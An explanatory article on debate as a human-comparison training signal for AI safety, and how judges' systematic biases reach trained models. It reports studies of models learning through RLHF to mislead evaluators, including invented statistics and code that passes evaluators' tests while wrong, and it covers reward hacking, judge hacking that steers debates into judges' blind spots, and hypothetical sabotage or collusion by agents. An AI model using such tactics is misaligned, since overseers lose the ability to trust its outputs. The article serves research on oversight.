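# AI safety via debate as a human comparison signal, and the judge biases it inherits

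## Comparing two answers and judging a debate

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue over the answer, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with a person as the judge. Many later experiments used a weaker AI model as the judge.

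The judge's verdict on who won is the only training signal. If the judge tends to favour long answers, or answers that match what they already believed, the debaters may learn to exploit that bias, or the opposing debater may talk the judge out of it. Which of these happens, and for which kinds of error, is an empirical question.

The judge of a debate chooses between two options, as people do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and far more widely used method. RLHF trains a model on a reward learned from people's choices between outputs. Christiano and Amodei worked on both methods, and the paper that brought RLHF to modern neural networks appeared eleven months before the debate proposal.

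### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The behaviour-producing part is the policy. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores a robot on scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a reward model, a neural network fitted to people's judgments of which behaviour is better. They tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran side by side:

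1. The policy acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to maximise the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person marked one clip as better, called a tie, or said that they could not tell.
3. Supervised learning refitted the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

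The raters were contractors who got a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Their instructions told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in the clip. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. With only 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, and 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

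To turn choices into numbers, the method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. If option A has score *a* and option B has score *b*, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Fitting the model adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A person who picks A adds a penalty of −log 0.73, about 0.31, and a person who picks B adds about 1.31. Choosing B therefore pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the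 odds of a win.

Reward models for language models are now trained in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives the Bradley–Terry form as the canonical one, with a chosen and a rejected piece of text in place of the two clips. When an AI model makes the choices instead of people, the method is called RLAIF. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and does not claim that human values really are single numbers. It also notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach a model about format or refusals but very little about subtle truthfulness.

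Under the plain formula, the chance that a person picks the worse option approaches zero as the gap between the two scores grows, but real raters still make occasional mistakes however easy the comparison is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. In the example above, this lowers the chance of choosing A from 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%, and the chance can't exceed 95% for any gap in scores.

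That is a model of random error, which averages out over many judgments, though more labels are needed to make up for it. On most of the Atari games, human feedback often did about as well as error-free artificial feedback that used 40% fewer labels, and Christiano and colleagues list labelling mistakes and disagreement between contractors among the possible reasons. The formula has no term for systematic error, which goes in the same direction each time, so a consistent bias in the raters enters the scores as if it were part of what they wanted.

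One such bias happened to help in the experiments. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, even though the game gave no points for trying. The policy trained on their choices beat one trained with a standard algorithm on the real score. In Pong, however, when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. The policy then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

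### The rules of the debate game

RLHF works as long as the rater can recognise a good output on seeing it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, so the robot can learn by imitation. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of an odd-shaped robot, but anyone can see whether the robot managed one, so it can learn from human comparisons. In still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but the alleged flaw may be bogus, so debate is set up as a game in which the first system can reply, the second can respond, and so on.

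Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning. The judge needs an instruction in ordinary language, and the suggested wording is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

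The paper's running example is choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists all the considerations for and against the two places. A debater who expects to lose an argument about beaches will not start one, so a single line of argument between two strong players can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. Similarly, a beginner at Go who could not assess a single move can still count the score at the end.

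Unlike in a debating club, a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points and ignoring the rest, and changing one's answer halfway counts as a defeat. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The reasoning is that if the honest side beats every liar, a system trained to win would end up honest.

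Debate rests on what Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The argument for it is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one fact that does not fit. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes a debate about quantum computing before a judge who does not know the field. One debater falsely claims that quantum computers can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. The opponent asks for the algorithm, the liar has to invent one, and the opponent presses on its details. With luck, the dispute comes down to a line of algebra that the judge can check.

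The premise can fail because of the debaters or the judge. A much stronger debater may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. The proposed remedy is self-play, in which one network plays both parts. Even when a debater does refute a lie, the refutation only helps if the judge recognises it.

Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory. A judge restricted to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle questions in the class NP by checking an answer directly. If the same judge reads a debate, they can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is far larger. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge never makes an error.

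### The MNIST experiment

The only experiment with results in the 2018 paper uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and involves no language or people. Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to name a digit from only six of its nonzero pixels, picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a second classifier, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. These classifiers then served as judges without further training. OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the work, says that the judge is a classifier and not a human.

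Two debaters saw the full image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge, a classifier, had six or four pixels. The debater whose digit the judge then scored higher won. A search procedure, rather than a neural network, chose the debaters' moves. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge's scores.

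| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate, liar free to change the false digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar commits to a false digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

For each image, the liar could try all nine false digits and the honest debater had to beat every one, so the debate figures are comparable with the classifier's accuracy over ten digits. The middle row shows that the liar did much better when it didn't have to commit to a lie in advance and could adapt it to the moves already played.

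OpenAI's explanation is that an image contains more pixels that support the truth than support a given lie. This is plausible for digits, but applying it to language requires some care, because debaters can make false statements in language, whereas they could not misreport a pixel.

The classifier's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this pattern. Debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so when the search found a lie the judge tended to believe, the honest debater could not rebut it by showing, for example, the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

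To test debate with people, Irving and colleagues built a website where two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about it freely, and may each reveal one pixel to a human judge. The honest player usually won in informal games, but the researchers left a formal study to others.

Debate is meant for AI systems more capable than their judges, but in 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks. This problem has shaped nearly all the research since. Irving and colleagues worked around it by giving the debaters an image the judge could not see, so that the debaters knew more than the judge instead of thinking better. When the hidden material is a text, the arrangement is called an information gap. Debaters then need a way to reveal parts of the text truthfully, such as verified quotations, because otherwise the judge has no way to settle a disagreement about what it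 says. An information gap is only a stand-in for a gap in ability, since a quotation can tell the judge what a story says but can't help them follow reasoning that is too hard for them.

### The two signals side by side

| | Preference comparison in RLHF | Verdict in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Two outputs, such as two clips or two replies | Two debaters, each with an answer and the arguments for it |
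| What the instructions ask | Which output is better | Which debater said the most useful true thing |
| Do the options answer each other? | No | Yes, each statement can attack the ones before it |
| Who gets the reward | The policy, according to the score its output receives from the reward model | The winning debater, at the loser's expense |

A debate that stops after the opening answers is a preference comparison. In the holiday example, a judge who could reliably rank any two destinations would need to hear only "Alaska" and "Bali", and a debater would have to name the best destination to be sure the opponent couldn't name a better one. The rest of the debate is for judges who cannot rank the options unaided. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe the difference as that between asking whether a person prefers A or B and asking whether they prefer A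 or B in light of an argument S.

Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the human verdict, using the same method as the 2017 work on preferences, and letting that model judge most of the debates. They expect it to need less data than the debaters because they assume judging is easier than debating. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving is less sure. If the judge model has to reach human level before anyone can train a debater against it, the method requires a solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. After training, a system may skip the debate and give the answer it would have opened with.

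Irving and colleagues present debate as an extension of learning from human judgments. Their introduction places preference-based learning at a middle level, for behaviour that people can judge but not perform, and debate at a higher one. Their conclusion counts debate as one of two proposals for aligning strong systems "based on human preferences". The other is amplification, in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones and an AI system answers those. Irving describes the history of the idea in the same order. He started from training on direct answers that people judge, then imagined adding a module to explain the answers and another to explain the explanations. This seemed ridiculous to him until he saw that each module could look for flaws in the one before. That made it a zero-sum game, and the Go program AlphaGo had just shown how well machines could learn such games.

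An example from the same interview shows how an extra argument might help a biased judge. Researchers sent employers pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name, which sounded white on one and black on the other. Employers called back the applicants with white-sounding names more often. A rater with that bias who only compares candidates will pass it into the training data. In a debate, one side can tell the judge to disregard the name and look at the education and experience.

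Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on how the judge treats their own bias. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once somebody points out the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts. But if the judge welcomes any statement that flatters the bias, the debates could be more biased than a direct question would have been. Irving and Askell suggest there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails, though they call this only an intuition.

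### Consultancy

Researchers need a condition without an opponent to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) established consultancy as the standard comparison. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the consultant receives an answer to defend and tries to persuade the judge of it. The judge may ask probing questions and then chooses between the two answers. The experiment runs once with the consultant on the correct side and once on the incorrect side, so the judge starts with even odds, as in a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still uses consultancy, with the consultant arguing for an assigned statement over three rounds of at most 100 words and the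 judge asking follow-up questions.

In a debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the sides respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two differences with a variant called double consultancy. Two consultants argue for the two answers without replying to each other, and the judge reads both sets of speeches before making one decision. If judges do better with a debate than with double consultancy, the improvement comes from refutation and not from having heard the other side. The distinction also matters for whether ordinary consultancy represents RLHF fairly, since an RLHF rater normally compares two outputs.

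## How a judge's errors reach the trained model

A training run uses thousands of verdicts, so one wrong verdict hardly matters. The effect of many wrong verdicts depends on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in 30% of debates, whatever the question. A debater who tells the truth then wins 70% of the time, compared with 30% for one who lies. Training moves a model towards whatever earns more reward on average, so it favours telling the truth as long as such a judge is right more often than not. Over 100 debates the honest win rate could easily fall anywhere between 61% and 79%, but over 10,000 it will usually be within one percentage point of 70%. If the judge errs 45% of the time, the honest side's lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10, and it takes about 19 times as many verdicts to establish that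 lead with the same confidence.

Suppose another judge is also right in 70% of debates, but all the errors fall on one subject, where a popular myth misleads the judge and the liar wins every time. A model that can recognise the subject learns to repeat the myth there and tell the truth elsewhere. With enough training, the first judge produces a model that is truthful on every question, while the second, equally accurate judge produces one that is truthful on 70% of them. If the second judge's errors fell on questions with nothing in common, the model would have no pattern to learn and the errors would act more like noise.

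Many human errors follow a pattern. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even trained judges show anchoring (sticking too close to a starting figure), hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. It adds that researchers have hardly examined the human judgments that alignment training depends on.

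### What models learn from biased raters

Most of the evidence on what such errors do in training comes from RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collect earlier findings that raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found more sycophancy in a model trained to be helpful. They also cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model using a reward model learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The trained model produced longer answers of lower quality.

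A developer can spot overlong answers by reading a few, but a model that has learned to make wrong answers look right is harder to catch. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model could mislead people, they prompted it to deceive. Wen and colleagues studied whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people when nobody asks it to.

An output's correctness, the rating a person gives it in limited time, and the reward used in training are distinct. The reward is an easily computed approximation of the rating, and training optimizes only the reward. Because the reward is derived from human ratings, it may share their weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit it may also mislead people.

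One of the two tasks was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on long texts. Wen and colleagues cut the options from four to two, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, separately with each of two reward models. One reward model was trained on data from ChatbotArena, where users compare replies from two models, and the other on people's ratings of answers with arguments, collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

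The other task was writing programs for APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with the human ratings almost as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between people). Still, the training signal for programming was simulated human feedback, and people judged the trained model's programs only in the final evaluation.

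For that evaluation, 35 freelancers judged the QuALITY answers and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the text, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Correct judgments earned a bonus.

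| | QuALITY, reward from argument ratings | QuALITY, reward from ChatbotArena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

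To check whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

The models had learned several ways to seem right. Before training, the QuALITY model sometimes began by defending answer A and finished by defending B. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler. To support one wrong answer about open-access publishing, the model made up economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one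 example, the later program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, against 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. AISI uses a similar example to explain why human oversight gets harder, in which a judge may be unable to tell from reading code whether it will run.

Wen and colleagues tested only small models on two tasks, and three minutes is not long enough to read 5,000 tokens with care. They did not test evaluators with more time or greater skill. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the same problem with an AI judge on mathematics questions. A single model trained directly on the judge's reward learned reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task properly.

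Wen and colleagues' evaluators each read one answer and one argument for it, with no rebuttal, much like the judge in consultancy. The experiment therefore measures the effect of persuasion without an opponent. In a debate, the opponent would have had a reason to point out that the publishing statistics were not in the text.

### Two kinds of bias in a small model

How much an opponent can do depends on the kind of bias. The following model is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a debate between an honest debater and a liar:

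P(honest side wins) = σ(q + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + b)))

Here *q* is the honest side's advantage in evidence and *b* is the judge's bias, negative when it favours the liar. With *q* = 1 and no bias, the honest side wins 73% of debates.

Suppose the judge is impressed by a confident tone, and that adopting one is worth 0.5 to either debater. The honest side then wins as follows:

| | Liar speaks plainly | Liar sounds confident |
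|---|---|---|
| Honest side speaks plainly | 73% | 62% |
| Honest side sounds confident | 82% | 73% |

Each debater gains by sounding confident, whatever the opponent does, so training should teach both to do it. Tone then stops affecting who wins, and the honest side's win rate returns to 73%. But the judge is as biased as before, and the trained models will go on sounding confident whether or not they have reason to. Either side can use this bias, and length and jargon may work the same way.

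A judge's prior belief in the false answer is different, because the honest debater cannot appeal to it without giving up the truth. If the belief is worth 1.2, the honest side's chance of winning is σ(1 − 1.2), or 45%. Lying then wins more often than honesty, so training rewards lying, and collecting more verdicts only makes this result more certain. If the judge also answers at random 10% of the time, the honest side's chance rises only to 45.5%, which is still below half. A rater's preference for sycophantic answers is a bias of this kind whenever the rater's own view is wrong.

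To overcome the belief, the honest debater has to raise *q* or lower the belief's weight. If the debate brings out enough evidence to raise *q* from 1 to 2, the honest side wins 69% of the time. If the honest debater instead points out the bias and the judge corrects for half of it, the honest side wins 60% of the time. But the liar can appeal to the belief, and if that raises its weight from 1.2 to 2, the honest side wins only 27% of the time. Irving and Askell warned of this danger in 2019.

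The model leaves out several things. A trick may hide the evidence as well as impress the judge. If both debaters use so much jargon that *q* falls from 1 to 0.4, the trick cancels out in *b*, but the honest side wins only 60% of the time. Some tricks also suit a liar better. An honest debater can match a confident tone but not invented statistics, so the honest side's win rate against them would stay at 62%. The model also gives the judge a single bias, but a real judge is reliable on some questions and unreliable on others, and the debaters' choice of arguments determines which questions the judge has to answer.

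### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a form of debate that still works when the judge makes systematic errors and nobody knows where they are. He treats the judge as a function *H*, the human oracle, which takes a question and returns an answer. *H* is partly random because people do not always answer the same way. The verifier *M* is an ideal procedure that breaks a hard question into smaller and smaller ones and puts the smallest to *H*. Running *M* in full would take far too many human answers, so debate shortens the process by having two debaters argue over which parts matter.

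The theory of debate normally assumes that the full procedure, run with real human answers, would give a safe result. Irving considers this "a lot to ask". The procedure can average out random errors by asking enough questions, but to avoid a systematic error it would have to find different questions that lead to the same conclusion and that the judge answers correctly.

He proposes a weaker assumption, that *H* is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, measured under a distribution μ that specifies how often each question comes up. He then changes the rules of the debate to allow for that many errors. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of the questions. Whenever the judge answers a marked question, Bob may replace that answer with any answer he likes.

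Letting one debater overrule the judge protects against false statements. If the judge errs on no more than an ε share of the questions, Bob can mark exactly those and correct the answers, so Alice can no longer win with a falsehood that depends on them. Irving states that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement would survive errors on an ε share of questions.

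A true statement can lose if its support is narrow. Suppose ε is 1% and Alice's argument depends on a single question. Bob can mark that question, reverse the answer and win. Alice needs an argument with enough independent support that Bob cannot remove it all by changing 1% of the answers. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, doubted that many statements have such arguments. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will ever stop. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs bear on any one program, so Bob could change every relevant answer. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Dai was not sure how far the analogy applies to human judges.

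The judge's error rate also depends on the choice of μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that well-trained debaters end up putting to the judge. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but if the debaters steer half of their final questions into that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that the judge answers nearly all of them correctly.

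Bob also cannot write out a rule that covers every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Cliff decides whether to reject each question before it goes to the judge, and is reset afterwards so that his answers stay consistent. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this. It is also unclear what happens to the original result when the debaters have limited computing power.

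Dai's main objection is that ε is hard to verify by experiment, as Irving wants, because many of the questions debate is meant for have no known right answer to compare the judge's with. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. In some cases, teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and comparing the ordinary judge's answers with theirs gives some idea of ε, provided that μ is known. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want done, then lower it a little. A higher ε protects against more errors but lets fewer true statements through, so this method finds the most protection that still allows progress. Irving concedes that it sets ε by what is competitive, not by what is safe, and says the option isn't "amazing".

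Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, objected that the post needs a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Tiredness may produce mostly random errors, but manipulation can produce errors in a direction the manipulator chooses. A fixed share ε cannot represent a judge whose error rate depends on what the debaters say.

### The assumption of good human input

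*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much would depend on the judge if a company relied on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest and continues this training while the agent is in use. Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and they aim to identify the missing evidence.

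One of the main assumptions, "good human input", is that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions the judge actually faces in debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training" and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions. Because a model would imitate the human judge in most debates, a developer would have to show that the people have limited systematic error and that the model copies them faithfully.

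Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse in fields where nobody can check the answers. In those fields researchers can look for known biases, but unknown ones remain. Buhl and colleagues add that nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be. Their main concern about the model that imitates the judges is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training.

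They make the judge's task easier by restricting the agent to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments. Moral and emotional biases should matter less there, though mistakes in reasoning remain. They also choose a setting in which a few bad actions cannot do much damage. They still assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, because the agent might behave badly precisely where the judge cannot notice.

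Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They are tentatively optimistic that better tools and a better choice of judges would help. They also suggest letting debaters block the types of claim that people tend to get wrong. This resembles Bob's power to reject questions, but applies to weaknesses that are already known.

### Judge hacking

If debaters can learn where a judge is unreliable, they do not have to wait for a question that the judge gets wrong. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, argued that they can steer a debate towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots". A paper he wrote with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), calls this kind of exploitation judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,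 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports their position that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims an opponent could bring into the debate, not just accurate on average.

This is another form of the problem of μ. An experiment that assigns debaters fixed statements measures how well judges do on those statements. Debaters who choose their own claims and have trained for a long time against the same judge may find much weaker spots. Wen and colleagues' programming model did something similar without an opponent or a chain of sub-questions. Its faulty programs passed tests that evaluators wrote only after training ended.

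Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the same debate, as a partial remedy. If seven jurors are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong only about 13% of the time. But if a common misconception makes each juror wrong 60% of the time on a question, the majority is wrong about 71% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Voudouris therefore says that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that voting can amplify a bias the jurors share.

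*SLMJury* (2026), which tests small AI models as judges of whether an answer is correct, gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If each of *K* judges has error rate *e*, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With ρ = 0, this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*, so nine judges have a ninth of the variance of one. With ρ = 0.5, nine judges have more than half the variance of one, and with ρ = 1 the extra judges make no difference. The best jury of three models in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that when most of the AI judges on a panel shared a false belief, majority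 voting preserved the error.

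## The OpenAI physics debates and the obfuscated arguments problem

In the second half of 2019 a team at OpenAI, with Irving as one of its four main researchers, tried debate with people in every role. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as finding ways for evaluators to get correct and helpful answers from experts in fields the evaluators do not know. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that have clear answers but confuse most people. Debaters who knew physics argued for a right and a wrong answer, and a judge who knew less picked the winner. The debaters' advantage was understanding the subject better, since they had no hidden text to quote from. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for than an information gap is.

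*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in later experiments, judges recruited through Positly, a platform for hiring research participants, often judged badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team therefore introduced a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. Some puzzles were also ambiguous. To keep the debates from turning into arguments about wording, the team let debaters put questions to a "question-definer", who ruled on what the puzzle meant without seeing the debate.

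### A rule for each kind of dishonest play

The first debates were free exchanges of text, and they worked poorly even with clever and motivated judges. A well-known puzzle helps illustrate the tactics behind this. It asks what happens to the water level in a pool when someone in a boat throws the anchor overboard. The level falls. In the boat, the anchor displaces its own weight of water, but on the bottom it displaces only its own volume, which is less because iron is denser than water. Suppose the dishonest debater has to argue that the level rises.

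If the opponent asks how much water the anchor displaced while it was still on board, the dishonest debater can change the subject by complaining that the puzzle does not give the boat's shape. To stop such evasion, Barnes and Christiano gave the debate a fixed structure. Each debater states a set of claims and may object to the other's claims. The debate then continues on one disputed claim, which the debaters break into smaller claims, and so on, a process theorists call recursion. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the judge only has to settle one narrow dispute.

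Narrowing still allowed claims that are true but misleading. "The anchor takes up room in the water" and "an object that takes up room pushes the water up" are both true, and an opponent who attacks either will lose. The dishonest debater has left out that the boat rises. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer is better, given the claims made in that round. The honest debater can choose this question for the next round and argue that the claims do not support the conclusion. The team also made every round a preference comparison. Instead of asking whether a claim is true, which is unclear for some sentences, they asked which of two answers to a sub-question is better.

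A dishonest debater could also exploit ambiguity. "The anchor displaces more water once it sinks" is true of the anchor alone and false of the boat and anchor together. A debater can leave the meaning open in an early round and later choose whichever one is convenient. The remedy is cross-examination, which works best with AI debaters. The developers save a copy of the model when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which claim the debate went on to examine, so it can't tailor its answers to that claim. A dishonest debater either commits to all the details in advance, which exposes the flaw, or gives inconsistent answers, which the opponent can quote to the judge. Irving's later proposal applies the same idea with Cliff, a saved copy of Bob.

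Human debaters can't be copied, so the team tried two substitutes for questioning a saved copy. In the first, a debater surprised by an answer under cross-examination could return to the point where the disputed term first appeared and change their own earlier answers. In the second, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the questions, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes on what they meant.

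Finally, if the debater who picks the next claim is chosen at random, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time they are chosen, and the debate never reaches a claim the judge can understand. Under the new rule, a debater gives up a small part of their score to pick the next claim. If only one debater is willing to do this, that debater picks. If both are willing, one is chosen at random. The debate ends when neither is willing.

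Evasion and ambiguity work because judges forget what a debater asked or said several rounds earlier. The rules give the opponent a way to make these lapses harmless, though judges still forget as much as before. Such rules can help only when the opponent knows what is wrong with the argument.

### Win-or-lose verdicts and overstated confidence

Even experts are sometimes unsure, so the debaters needed to be able to state probabilities. But training a debater to win as often as possible would then teach it to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's figure is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

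The judge makes no mistake in any of these debates, but a verdict, like a preference comparison, shows only which side did better, not by how much. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these verdicts would score the exaggerated figure about 3.9 above the honest one, because that gap corresponds to a 98% chance of being chosen.

The team replaced winning with a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating their real belief. The logarithmic rule gives a debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be the case:

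| | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater (98%) | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest debater (99.99%) | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The expected score is 0.98 times the first column plus 0.02 times the second. The dishonest debater outscores the honest one by 0.02 in 98 cases out of 100 and scores 5.3 lower in the other two. On average, the honest debater scores 0.086 higher. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under the new rule, debaters maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

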